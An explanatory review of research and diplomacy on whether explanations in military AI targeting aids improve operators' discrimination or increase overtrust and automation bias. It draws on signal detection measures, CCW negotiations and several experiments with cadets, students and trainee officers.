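# Whether explanations in targeting aids improve operator judgment or increase overtrust

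## What targeting aids show and how overtrust is measured

A targeting aid is software that detects, classifies or recommends possible military targets for a person to accept or reject. Some aids draw a box around a vehicle in drone footage and label it. Others search intercepted calls, location records and old imagery, and propose a building or a named person as a target. The United States has the Maven Smart System, Israel has used Gospel and Lavender in Gaza, and Ukraine runs several programs that pool battlefield sensor data and recommend responses. Much of the appeal of these aids is that they save time and staff. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin report in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven with twenty people, performed about as well as a targeting cell in the Iraq war that had relied on more than two thousand.

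Fewer people then review more recommendations, some of which are wrong. An aid may mistake a civilian lorry for a rocket launcher, or propose a house as a target when its occupants have changed since the data came in. The operator, who may be any analyst, pilot, gunner or approving officer reviewing the aid's recommendation, has to catch such mistakes. Some experiments suggest that showing the aid's reasons mainly makes people agree with it more often, including when it is wrong, although many people expect reasons to help operators catch mistakes. In this debate, an explanation is anything displayed that shows why the aid recommends what it does or why it might be wrong. Specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, use the broader term transparency for how much an interface shows of an aid's state, reasoning, predictions and limits.

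An explanation may lead an operator to trust the aid more, accept more of its recommendations, or get better at telling correct recommendations from incorrect ones. Any of these can happen without the others, so a study that measures only one doesn't show whether the others changed.

### From the recommendation to the decision

In an invented example, an analyst is watching drone video when the aid draws a box around a vehicle beside a barn and labels it a rocket launcher. The aid may also show a confidence figure, such as 87%, and an explanation. The analyst can look at the video again, ask for other intelligence, or decide without doing either. Accepting the label sends the vehicle to the next stage, where another officer may consider a strike or assign a weapon, while rejecting it removes the vehicle from the queue. The time for this ranges from hours to the few seconds that early press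 reports described in Gaza, though Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong.

A confidence figure shows how strongly the aid's calculation favours the label, but not why. It can also mislead operators if, for example, only 70% of the vehicles that the aid labels as launchers with 87% confidence are launchers.

Explanations differ in what they let the analyst check. Sensor evidence points back to the raw signal. For example, the aid might highlight a long tube on the bed of the vehicle, and the analyst can judge whether it is a length of pipe. Source data consists of the records the aid used, such as a dated photograph, an intercepted call, or an entry in a database of known sites. If the database entry is two years old, the analyst has a reason for doubt that highlighted video would not reveal.

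Written reasons, such as "launch tube, heavy chassis, close to a known depot", are quick to read. But they mostly restate the recommendation at greater length unless each phrase leads to something the analyst can inspect, and a language model can write fluent reasons for a wrong label as easily as for a right one. Statements of why the aid errs describe the aid in general, not the particular vehicle. The analyst might learn, for example, that the aid was trained on desert imagery and confuses pipe lorries with launchers in wooded country. Researchers first found an explanation raising unwarranted trust when they used a statement of this kind in experiments in which students searched slides of terrain at Fort Sill, Oklahoma, for a camouflaged soldier, even though one would expect such a warning to make people warier.

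Any explanation can itself be wrong. The aid may highlight the tube when its calculation was actually based on the depot down the road. An analyst who then checks the tube is checking something irrelevant to the aid's mistake.

### Trust, reliance and bias

Trust is an attitude, the belief that the aid will help in an uncertain situation, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is the behaviour of following the aid's recommendations. Officers may accept recommendations from an aid they doubt because they are short of time or their superiors expect it. They may also check every recommendation from an aid they admire.

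Overtrust is trust greater than the aid's reliability warrants. A questionnaire alone cannot establish it, because the same high trust score may be sensible for an aid that is right 99% of the time and dangerous for one that is right 60% of the time. The corresponding behaviours are easier to identify. Over-reliance is following a wrong recommendation, and under-reliance is rejecting a correct one.

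Automation bias is one of two psychological tendencies behind much of the worry. It is the tendency to rely on an automated cue instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. It produces errors of commission, in which people act on wrong guidance, and errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the automation gave no alert. An analyst who approves the pipe lorry makes an error of commission, while one who overlooks a real launcher because the aid drew no box around it makes an error of omission. An experiment built on accepting or rejecting recommendations cannot detect the second kind of error. Good performance by the aid does not eliminate automation bias and may increase it. According to a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

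Algorithm aversion, the opposite of overtrust, is reluctance to follow an algorithm's advice even when the advice is as good as or better than the alternative. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the American cruiser USS Vincennes, which shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. In their account, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, substituted a wrong judgment of their own. Under-reliance can harm one's own side through missed strikes, and it can also kill civilians when operators ignore a correct output of "not a target".

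### Four outcomes and two measures

Each decision has one of four outcomes, depending on whether the recommendation was right and whether the operator accepted it.

| | Recommendation is right | Recommendation is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Operator accepts | Correct acceptance | Over-reliance (an approved error) |
| Operator rejects | Under-reliance | Correct rejection (a caught error) |

The table can be summarised by H, the share of right recommendations that the operator accepts, and F, the share of wrong ones they accept. An explanation that helps operators catch errors should lower F. If an explanation lowers H just as much, it has only made operators less willing to accept recommendations, whether right or wrong.

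Signal detection theory, a statistical account of how people make yes-or-no judgments from uncertain evidence, separates pickiness from skill. It assumes that every recommendation leaves the operator with some impression of how convincing it is. Right recommendations look more convincing on average, but there is overlap, and the operator accepts whatever passes a personal threshold. The theory treats the impressions as two bell curves of equal width, one for right recommendations and one for wrong ones, and describes the operator with two numbers:

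d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well the operator tells right recommendations from wrong ones. It is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, in standard deviations. Response bias, c, is the position of the threshold. It is 0 when the threshold is midway between the peaks, and lower when the operator accepts recommendations more readily.

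The formulas for d′ and c follow from placing the peaks at +d′/2 and −d′/2 and the threshold at c. The share of right recommendations above the threshold then gives z(H) = d′/2 − c, and the share of wrong ones gives z(F) = −d′/2 − c. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives z(H) − z(F) = d′, and adding them gives z(H) + z(F) = −2c. An operator who accepts right and wrong recommendations at the same rate has a d′ of 0, whatever that rate is.

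Suppose an aid makes 100 recommendations, 90 of them right. Without explanations, the operator accepts 80% of the right recommendations and 40% of the wrong ones. With explanations, those rates rise to 90% and 70%.

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct acceptances (of 90) | 72 | 81 |
| Right recommendations lost to rejection | 18 | 9 |
| Approved errors (of 10) | 4 | 7 |
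| Correct rejections | 6 | 3 |
| Correct decisions in all | 78 | 84 |
| d′ | 1.10 | 0.76 |
| c | −0.29 | −0.90 |

With the explanation, correct decisions rise from 78 to 84, but the operator also approves seven wrong recommendations instead of four, and d′ falls by almost a third. Accuracy rises only because right recommendations far outnumber wrong ones, so a ten-percentage-point increase in approvals of right recommendations outweighs a thirty-point increase in approvals of wrong ones. If the aid were right 75% of the time, the same behaviour would leave accuracy unchanged, and with a worse aid accuracy would fall.

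Accuracy is an odd goal here, because someone who approved all 100 recommendations without looking would make 90 correct decisions, more than the operator makes in either column, but would approve every error. With the explanation, the operator rejects nine fewer right recommendations and approves three more wrong ones. Anyone who considers an approved error more than three times as bad as a lost target should therefore prefer the display without the explanation, and that threshold is very low when the error is a strike on a family's house.

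The two measures also separate the causes of the added errors. If the operator had kept a d′ of 1.10 and only lowered the threshold until 90% of the right recommendations passed, about 57% of the wrong ones would have passed too, raising the average number of approved errors from 4 to 5.7. The remaining 1.3 come from poorer discrimination between right and wrong recommendations. Instructions to be stricter might reverse the shift in the threshold, but they would not improve the operator's discrimination.

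Sensitivity is hard to estimate when the aid makes few errors. With only ten wrong recommendations, accepting one more or one fewer of them would change the d′ of 1.10 to 0.84 or 1.37. If an operator accepts all or none of them, z has no finite value and the researcher has to apply a correction. An experimenter can get a steadier estimate by making the aid err more often than a fielded system would, but participants may then become more suspicious than real operators would be.

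### Whether operators need explanations

The argument for requiring explanations is fundamentally legal. In the Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024), Scott Sullivan, a professor at the US Military Academy at West Point, argues that commanders cannot make the judgments that international humanitarian law requires if they do not know what an aid's output is based on. The law obliges an attacker to verify that a target is a military objective. Sullivan doubts that a commander could do that without knowing what information the aid used to identify the target and how the aid weighed it. Commanders must also take constant care to spare civilians, which requires them to track changes in the situation, including changes in the facts that made something a target.

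Sullivan sees the same difficulty in deciding who may be attacked. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities, but there is no agreed definition of direct participation, and the US Navy's legal handbook tells combatants to make an honest determination based on all the relevant facts available. Combatants cannot consider facts that the aid does not show them. Sullivan is more worried about proportionality, the weighing of expected harm to civilians against military advantage. If an aid has already done part of this weighing out of the commander's view, the commander has lost some control over the result and does not know how much.

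Much of this argument concerns evidence about the target. A dated photograph and an intercepted call might let a commander verify a building even if nobody could trace the calculation that picked it out. But Sullivan also wants commanders to know how the aid weighed the evidence, and the essay gives reasons for pessimism about that. Sullivan attributes the opacity of military AI to secrecy, to most people's lack of technical knowledge, and above all to a mismatch between how neural networks work and how humans reason, which more knowledge of mathematics or computing would not remove. If the mismatch is that deep, any account of the aid's reasoning that fits on an operator's screen will be a simplification, and possibly a misleading one. Sullivan also mentions the common belief among AI researchers that better-performing models tend to be harder to explain, which would mean that armed forces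 have to give up some accuracy to get explanations.

The philosopher Nathan Gabriel Wood is more doubtful in *Explainable AI in the military domain* (2024). Wood points out that many autonomous weapons contain no AI, and that most military systems that do contain it use models simple enough to explain easily. For the remaining, opaque systems, Wood thinks explanations mainly help the people who design and troubleshoot them and do much less for those who use them in the field. Wood considers human-machine teaming, meaning how well people and systems work together, more important, and warns that explainability could damage it by creating the impression that an explainable system will make few mistakes. Wood cautions against expecting too much of explainable AI but does not oppose it.

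Sullivan and Wood both want operators to question the aid, but they make different guesses about how explanations affect behaviour, which the measures above can test. On Sullivan's view, operators who can see the basis of a recommendation are better placed to challenge it, so F should fall while H stays steady, and d′ should rise. If Wood's warning is right, the explanation reassures operators, so c falls and both F and H rise. Neither argument settles the matter, because Sullivan's concerns what a commander needs to know and Wood's concerns what an explanation might lead people to assume. Both could be right about different displays. An old date on a photograph gives an operator something to object to, while a paragraph of confident prose may not. Accountability is a separate reason to provide explanations, because investigators may need a record of why an aid proposed a strike, even if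 it did not help the operator at the time.

### What governments have agreed on automation bias

Official enthusiasm for explanations has cooled somewhat. Sullivan's essay for the Lieber Institute says that the Pentagon's research agency DARPA launched a programme on explainable AI in 2016, arguing that future soldiers would need it to "appropriately trust" their machines, and that NATO made explainability and traceability a principle of its first AI strategy. NATO's revised strategy kept the principle but set no goals for achieving it. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a non-binding text that the United States and other countries adopted in 2023, does not mention explainability. Its signatories commit to transparent and auditable methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation. These commitments cover how developers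 build a system but do not specify what its operator sees.

Nearly 60 countries had endorsed the Declaration by October 2024. Kahn and colleagues quote its provision on automation bias, under which states should train the people who use military AI, or approve its use, well enough to understand what the systems can and cannot do. The training is meant to help them make judgments suited to the context and "mitigate the risk of automation bias". The remedy these governments agreed on is therefore knowledge of an aid's general limits. Of the kinds of explanation above, this is closest to a statement of why the aid errs.

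The other main text is the *Rolling text* (2025) of the GGE on LAWS, a United Nations group of governmental experts that meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. It characterises lethal autonomous weapon systems as able to identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention in those tasks. A targeting aid that waits for an operator's yes or no before each attack seems to fall outside that description, so the text matters here mainly as a sign of what states are prepared to accept about operators and automation bias.

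Its May 2025 version, which Kahn and colleagues quote, called for measures to "detect, correct or mitigate" automation bias as far as possible. By December the verbs had changed to "prevent and mitigate", as Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* notes. Detecting automation bias requires examining operators' decisions, for instance by measuring F. Prevention can rest on training and design without anyone checking the result, so the change arguably weakened the one part of the text that pointed towards measurement. The December text also recommends training for operators and the chain of command, along with "understandable human-machine interfaces", but it sets no test of whether an interface improves anyone's judgment.

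The explainability requirement was removed from the draft text on lethal autonomous weapons, restored and then removed again. An early version asked states to ensure that the effects of these weapons were explainable to those responsible for using them. The December version omitted this clause, and Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) asked for its return, calling such qualities essential to meaningful human control. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) welcomed an explainability requirement in the July 2026 draft. On 1 September, during the group's last session, Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) urged delegates to keep it.

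Some governments tied explainability to the user's judgment. In the United Nations' transcript of the *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Australia's delegate wanted systems to be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgment, and the British delegate wanted their outputs to be explainable to the people who decide on development and use. On 3 September the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, circulated a revised draft that no longer obliged states to ensure that people understand what a system can do. Under the new wording, states should ensure that its capabilities can be understood. In the United Nations transcript of that morning, in den Bosch explained that understanding itself is difficult to ensure. The concession is realistic, but it moves the requirement from the operator's understanding to the machine's properties, and an operator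 may still not read a display that they could understand.

The same draft omitted the word "explainable". According to the United Nations transcript, delegates from Chile, Pakistan, Austria and Peru regretted the omission, while the United States wanted to delete the whole subparagraph, which still required predictability, reliability and traceability. Israel supported deletion because it was unclear what standards such terms set or how they related to humanitarian law. Delegates objected less to the two paragraphs on bias, though Britain and Switzerland thought the words "as feasible" might weaken the duty to prevent and mitigate it. The chair removed those words and left both paragraphs open for further work.

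The group adopted its final report by consensus the next day. The report's measures for reducing risk are based on a requirement that the use and expected effects of the weapons can be understood, in den Bosch told diplomats preparing for the convention's review conference (United Nations transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). Austria's delegate complained at the same meeting that a few delegations had forced late changes and the deletion of important paragraphs. The review conference in November ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty because of American and Russian opposition, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), so what the experts agreed about automation bias does not bind any state.

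## How often people follow wrong target identifications

Governments have agreed that states should mitigate automation bias, but researchers have rarely measured how common it is among soldiers. This section starts with advice given without reasons, because that is the baseline an explanation has to improve on. Three sets of experiments produced very different results. American cadets seldom abandoned a correct answer when an AI contradicted it, while American students and online volunteers changed their answers in most cases. Australian trainee officers did about equally well whether an AI's labels were right, wrong or absent.

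### Aircraft identification at West Point

Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. They reused a survey experiment that 9,000 adults from nine countries had taken in 2022, which Horowitz and Kahn described in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). They compared the cadets with the 702 earlier respondents who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

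Participants used the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They completed five untimed practice rounds with feedback, then ten real rounds in which they had ten or seven seconds for each aircraft and some features were partly or wholly hidden. In most rounds, after answering, they received a recommendation from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could keep or change their answer. The recommendation included a sentence about its source but no reasons. The sentence said that the source had "undergone extensive testing and training" for such conditions or was still undergoing it. The researchers randomised the source, the description and whether the recommendation was right, so an adviser described as well tested was wrong as often as one described as still in testing.

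Kahn and colleagues counted errors only for AI advice in the easier rounds, because in many of the harder ones nobody could have confirmed the answer by eye. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. Both groups failed to follow correct advice much more often, cadets in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%. Kahn and colleagues conclude that people discount correct advice more than they accept wrong advice, and that whatever protects cadets from automation bias does not make them less averse to algorithms.

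The cadets also responded to the description of testing, switching in 8.5% of rounds when the source was described as well tested and in 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. Whether the source was an AI or a human made no significant difference. Among the comparable civilians, neither detail mattered. Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Trusting a well-tested source more would be sensible in a real unit, but in the experiment the description had no connection with which recommendations were wrong. The results show that one line about an aid can change how readily people follow it, but not that the cadets got any better at spotting its mistakes.

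### What the percentages count

On easy rounds where the AI's advice was wrong, cadets gave in to it about 7.8% of the time (20 of about 258 trials) and the public about 18.0% (143 of about 796). These rates are about twice the figures of 3.9% and 9.0%, which are percentages of 516 cadet trials and 1,592 public trials. Those totals seem to include all easy rounds with AI advice, and the advice was right in roughly half of them.

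The regression in the same paper confirms this. Kahn and colleagues ran it on 870 trials in which the AI's advice was wrong, and adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, knowledge of AI and attitudes to it. The predicted error rates were 8.3% for cadets (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and 18.2% for the public (15.0% to 21.3%). Even these rates are lower than F, the share of all wrong recommendations that people accept, because they count only participants who switched to the AI's wrong answer. They leave out those who misidentified the aircraft first, then received the same wrong identification from the AI and accepted it.

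The choice of denominator matters more for algorithm aversion. The cadets' 44.4% is 229 trials, which would be 89% of the roughly 258 in which the advice was right. The cadets had identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, so they can't have needed correcting that often. The count apparently includes every trial in which a cadet did not switch after right advice, even when the cadet's first answer was already right.

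A rough correction is possible. Suppose that half the advice was right and that the cadets' first answers were as accurate as in practice.

| | AI contradicted a wrong first answer | AI contradicted a right first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated trials | 59 | 199 |
| Cadet switched | 29 | 20 |
| Cadet kept the first answer | 30 | 179 |
| Resulting error | 30 cases of under-reliance | 20 cases of over-reliance |

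On these assumptions, cadets rejected about half of the corrections they needed and accepted about a tenth of the suggestions that would mislead them. Under-reliance was about five times as likely as over-reliance when each was possible, but only moderately more common in absolute numbers, because the cadets' first answers were usually right. Only the 20 switches to a wrong answer come directly from the published counts, and small changes in the assumptions would change the other figures considerably. Still, the paper's contrast between 44% and 4% greatly exaggerates the gap.

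### Why the cadets did better

Even when a participant really does reject correct advice, the reason is unclear. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that the participant may distrust the aid or be confident in their own first judgment, and the design cannot separate the two. Horowitz and Kahn's larger survey suggests that confidence plays a part. People who had got every practice aircraft wrong changed their answers after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with perfect practice scores. Some participants who rejected correct advice may therefore have had good reason to trust their own judgment, rather than an aversion to algorithms.

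Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education explains the cadets' lower error rate but say they cannot prove it. The groups also differed in other ways. The cadets were all at one American institution, took the survey three years later, after chatbots had become familiar, and earned a small course bonus for completing it. They were also much better at the task. The public scored 52% in practice, barely above chance, and someone who is guessing loses little by following an adviser. However, practice scores did not predict errors once the researchers had taken West Point attendance into account, which counts against a simple explanation based on skill.

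Knowledge of AI did not predict errors in the regression either, but the regression could detect only a steady rise or fall. In the earlier survey, the estimated chance of switching after AI advice rose from 20% among people with the least background in AI to 25% in the middle, then fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret the peak as automation bias in people who know just enough to feel confident. But half the recommendations were right, so the peak shows a greater readiness to follow advice in general, and some of the switches were improvements.

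General trust in AI was a poor guide to how often people followed wrong advice. The cadets scored slightly higher than the public on the general index of trust in AI, at 0.61 against 0.59, but followed wrong advice less than half as often. They were more positive about AI's benefits but more doubtful that it is more accurate than people. Among cadets, those who disagreed with that claim outnumbered those who agreed by 6.9 percentage points, while among the public those who agreed led by 26.6 points. Combining such answers into a single score would have hidden this difference in views about accuracy, which seems to matter most for catching mistakes.

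The design could not measure errors of omission. Participants also committed to an answer before they received advice, whereas many real targeting aids present their answer first, for example by drawing a box around a vehicle.

### Random advice about drone strikes

Answering first did not protect participants from overtrusting a robot's advice in two simulated drone-strike experiments. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested 135 students at a Californian university and then 423 Americans online. In each of twelve trials, participants saw eight aerial photographs for 650 milliseconds each, with a symbol on each photograph indicating enemies or civilians. They then saw one of the photographs again without its symbol, tried to recall which symbol it had carried, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. After receiving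 a robot's opinion, they answered again and chose whether to fire a missile or withdraw. To make participants take the task seriously, the researchers showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the destruction after a drone strike.

The robot told participants that it could make mistakes and that the decisions were theirs. It agreed with them in half the trials and disagreed in the other half, regardless of which answer was right. When it disagreed, participants reversed their identification in 58.3% of cases in the first experiment and 67.3% in the second. When it agreed, they almost never changed their minds. Their decisions to fire or withdraw showed the same pattern, with reversals in 61.9% and 66.7% of disagreements.

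In trials where the robot disagreed with the participant, accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8% among the students and from 65.0% to 41.3% online. Holbrook and colleagues summarise these drops of 18 and 24 percentage points as a loss of about 20%. Across all trials the drop was about half as large, because accuracy hardly changed when the robot agreed. Deferring to the robot lowered accuracy because the participants were better at the task than it was. If the robot disagrees at random, someone who is right 72% of the time is also right in about 72% of the disagreements, and always deferring would reduce their accuracy in those trials to about 28%.

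Participants could not know this, since they never learned whether an answer had been right. On average they rated their confidence in their first answers at only 55 or 56 out of 100. In the online experiment they also rated the robot better at the task than themselves (3.8 against 2.9 on a five-point scale). Anyone who believes both has a reason to defer to the robot. How often the robot agreed with them was also a poor clue to its reliability. An adviser that was right 90% of the time would have agreed with a typical student in about eight of the twelve trials, and this one agreed in six. The participants overtrusted the robot, but few of them could have discovered how unreliable it was.

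Participants who changed their answer to match the robot's had been less confident at the start than those who kept theirs. Among students, initial confidence averaged 49 for those who changed and 66 for those who did not, and the online averages were 50 and 67. Students who changed their answer were no more confident afterwards, averaging 48, so they had adopted the robot's answer without being convinced by it. Participants also gave up wrong first answers more readily than right ones, so they kept some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

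People who rated the robot as more intelligent reversed more often. They gave these ratings after the trials, so some may have been justifying what they had already done. Still, general attitudes to AI did not predict errors at West Point, so people's opinion of the particular aid may matter more than their opinion of AI in general.

The robot's appearance mattered little. A life-sized humanoid was no more persuasive than its projection on a screen. Online, participants reversed their own identification in 65.1% of disagreements with a plain machine that gave its verdict in a text box, compared with 67.9% for the animated humanoid. Targeting aids look much more like the text box. In both experiments, participants were less willing to reverse an identification of civilians than one of enemies. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that it may be harder to persuade people to harm someone than to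 persuade them not to, which would be some protection against an aid that labels civilians as targets. They also stress that the task does not resemble real military procedures.

### Labels on a gunner's screen

In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues gave participants a view of the target closer to a soldier's and found that AI had almost no effect. The participants, 81 trainee officers from the Australian Defence Force Academy, played a gunner protecting a reconnaissance party with a remote weapon. Each watched twelve clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger appeared, carrying a firearm in some clips and a camera or phone in others. The trainees could shoot with a mouse click, but only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some clips had labels that imitated Athena AI, a commercial system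 that draws boxes around objects in video and names them. Some of these labels were wrong.

Neither the presence nor the accuracy of the labels made a statistically significant difference to whether the trainees decided correctly. Dobos and colleagues suggest that some trainees may have ignored the labels entirely because the researchers had warned them that labels could be wrong. They also suggest that people may prefer what they see for themselves to second-hand information, especially when the stakes are high, and may feel more comfortable with their own senses than with an unfamiliar technology. The warning is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Holbrook's robot also warned people that it could be wrong, and they deferred to it anyway.

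Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026) report in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* that labels had no significant effect on the decisions of 54 trainees. They first suspected that the footage was too clear for labels to matter, so they darkened and blurred the clips and tested 27 others. Correct decisions fell from 77.6% to 69.4%, and the labels still had no significant effect, though with 27 people only a large effect would have shown up. In one set of blurred clips, the estimated chance of a correct decision about a figure in military clothing with a rifle was 87% with wrong labels and about 70% with none, and the underlying difference fell just short of significance. Labels may well matter when the picture is poor, but the experiment was too small to tell.

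In clear footage with wrong labels, trainees made the correct decision about a figure in military clothing an estimated 94% of the time when the figure carried a rifle, but only 32% of the time when it carried a camera. They shot the person with the camera in about two-thirds of cases, which Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues attribute to the camera's unusual shape. Correct labels did not measurably improve decisions overall, but the statistical model estimates a single label effect for all objects, so a correct label on the camera may have helped a little. Even so, the trainees can't have relied on their own perception simply because it was good enough without the labels, since it was often wrong.

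### Why the results differ

| | Kahn and colleagues | Holbrook and colleagues | Dobos and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 236 US cadets, 702 young civilians | 135 students, 423 online volunteers | 81 Australian trainee officers |
| Evidence | Visible features of an aircraft | Memory of a symbol no longer on screen | Live view of a person and an object |
| Form of advice | Second opinion after a first answer | Second opinion after a first answer | Labels on the video |
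| Description of the aid | Well tested or still in testing | Able to process the images, but fallible | Possibly wrong |
| Main measure | Switches to wrong answers | Reversals after disagreement | Correct decisions with and without labels |

The rates in the first two studies differ partly because they were calculated differently. Holbrook and colleagues calculated reversals only for trials in which the robot disagreed, while Kahn and colleagues calculated switching for all rounds with advice. Random advice contradicts a first answer half the time, so the West Point rates must be doubled to make them comparable. The text of the West Point paper reports overall switching of 6.5% for cadets and 11.6% for the public, but its summary tables report 14% and 23%. Doubling gives 13% and 23% of disagreements using the lower figures, or 28% and 46% using the higher ones. With either set, people switched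 less often in the aircraft task than in the drone-strike task, where the rates were 58% and 67%.

Much of the remaining difference is probably due to how much people could check. Participants in the aircraft task had seen features that they could compare with a guide. In the drone-strike task the decisive symbol had vanished, so participants had only a faint memory to weigh against the robot's identification. Confidence also mattered within each experiment, which fits this account. In the aircraft survey, people switched about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds, where they had less information. Still, the Australian trainees who mistook cameras for weapons show that having something to look at is not enough by itself.

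The kind of advice differed too. The robot answered the same question as the participants, and repeated its disagreement if they kept their answer. The Australian labels named objects, and trainees still had to judge hostile intent. Where civilians carry weapons, a correct label of "rifle" doesn't settle that. A trainee could believe the label and still make the same decision as without it. The Australian result is therefore weaker evidence of distrust than it first appears.

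Military status is the hardest factor to isolate, because no experiment gave soldiers and civilians the same task at the same time under the same conditions. In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions* (2025), an AI's behaviour affected the decisions of military cadets playing drone operators, who weighed the presence of enemies against the risk of collateral damage. The cadets also reported feeling less responsible when they worked with the AI.

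Military users seem to rely on aids too little more often than too much, at least when they can see the target for themselves. The evidence for this includes the corrected West Point figures, the Australian trainees' failure to benefit from correct labels, and algorithm aversion among Israeli personnel. But the cadets and trainees were students who used an unfamiliar aid for a few minutes, and its advice was wrong about as often as it was right. Research on consistently accurate automation suggests that an operator who has watched an aid get hundreds of identifications right may check it less. Short deadlines may also change how much operators rely on it. The civilian results suggest that an experienced operator could rely on the aid too much when they have nothing independent to check it against.

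People who ignore correct advice need different explanations from people who follow wrong advice. A persuasive explanation could save a life if it convinces a trainee to heed the aid's label before shooting someone who is holding a camera. It would make matters worse for a student who abandons a correct memory because a robot disagrees. That student needs an explanation that shows the robot has no good grounds for disagreeing.

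## Telling people why an aid makes mistakes: the Fort Sill experiments

Governments favour training as the remedy for automation bias, and such training would teach operators an aid's general limits, including why it errs. Around 2000, the psychologist Mary Dzindolet of Cameron University in Oklahoma and colleagues at other universities and the US Army Research Laboratory began to study how students used an imperfect aid. They later found that students who learnt why the aid erred trusted it more, even when it was worse at the task than they were. In earlier experiments in the series, students had often refused to rely on an aid that outperformed them, so their trust had room to rise.

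### Seeing the aid's verdict first

In the task described in *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001), students saw about 200 slides of terrain at Fort Sill, an army post in Oklahoma, for about three-quarters of a second each. About half of the slides contained one soldier, who was sometimes easy to see and sometimes well camouflaged. After each slide, the students took as long as they liked to decide whether a soldier had been there, and rated their confidence. The researchers told them that missing a soldier and reporting one who was not there were equally serious errors.

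The researchers described the aid, a "contrast detector", as a computer routine that scanned each photograph for contrasts suggesting a human being. If the routine found that a soldier was probably there, the student saw the word "present" and a red circle. Otherwise the student saw "absent" and a green circle. The slide was gone by the time students answered, so they could not look again to check the aid's result.

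In *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems*, a 2001 paper by the same researchers, 91 students judged 226 slides with or without this aid. Those with the aid saw its answer before giving their own and knew that it was right about 60%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on their group. They erred on 27% of the slides the aid got wrong and 13% of the slides it got right.

Each slide had only two possible answers, so a student who erred when the aid was wrong had given the same answer as the aid. The 27% is therefore F, the share of wrong recommendations accepted, and H is 87%. Treating the averages as those of one operator gives a d′ of about 1.74 and a c of about −0.26. Dzindolet and colleagues concluded that misuse (over-reliance) was more common than disuse (under-reliance).

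That conclusion is weaker than it looks, because even students who used the aid sensibly would show the same pattern. Suppose that the aid's errors fall equally on easy and hard slides. A student who ignores the aid will then have the same error rate on slides it judged correctly and slides it misjudged. A student who pays any attention to it will make fewer errors when it is right and more when it is wrong. The gap between the two rates therefore shows that the aid influenced students, but not that they relied on it too much.

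More worryingly, students relied on the 90% aid no more than on the 60% one, although they knew the difference. Applying the average error rates to all three groups gives a rough idea of the consequences.

| Aid's accuracy | 60% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slides the aid misjudged (of 226) | 90 | 57 | 23 |
| Student errors that agreed with the aid | 24 | 15 | 6 |
| Student errors that contradicted the aid | 18 | 22 | 26 |

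Over-reliance caused more errors than under-reliance with the worst aid, but with the best aid, under-reliance caused about four times as many errors as over-reliance. A student who had copied the 90% aid would have made 23 errors instead of about 32. As at West Point, rejecting good advice did more harm than accepting bad advice, at least if both errors are equally serious.

### Seeing the verdict after answering

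In other studies, the students answered and rated their confidence before the aid's verdict appeared. The researchers measured reliance once, after all 200 slides. They offered 50 cents in cafeteria coupons for each correct answer in ten randomly chosen trials, and each student decided whether their own answers or the aid's would count. Among students who had learnt that the aid had done far better than they had, 81% chose their own answers. In an experiment by Moes and colleagues that Dzindolet and colleagues also describe, 67% ignored the aid's decisions after learning that it had made half as many errors as they had.

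Students gave up little money by choosing their own answers. A student who was wrong on 20% of the slides could expect $4.00 from ten answers, compared with $4.50 from an aid that made half as many errors. The students' written justifications suggest that distrust was only part of the reason for this choice. In one experiment, 23% wrote that they trusted the aid less than themselves. Among students whose aid had made about as many errors as they had, 71% pointed out that they would earn no more by choosing it. Some felt they ought to be paid for their own work, including 44% of those whose adviser was another student and 17% of those whose adviser was the contrast detector.

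Dzindolet and colleagues attribute the contrast between the studies largely to when people see the aid's verdict. Seeing it before answering encourages automation bias, while people who have already answered tend to underuse the aid. The researchers call this evidence indirect because it comes from comparing separate studies.

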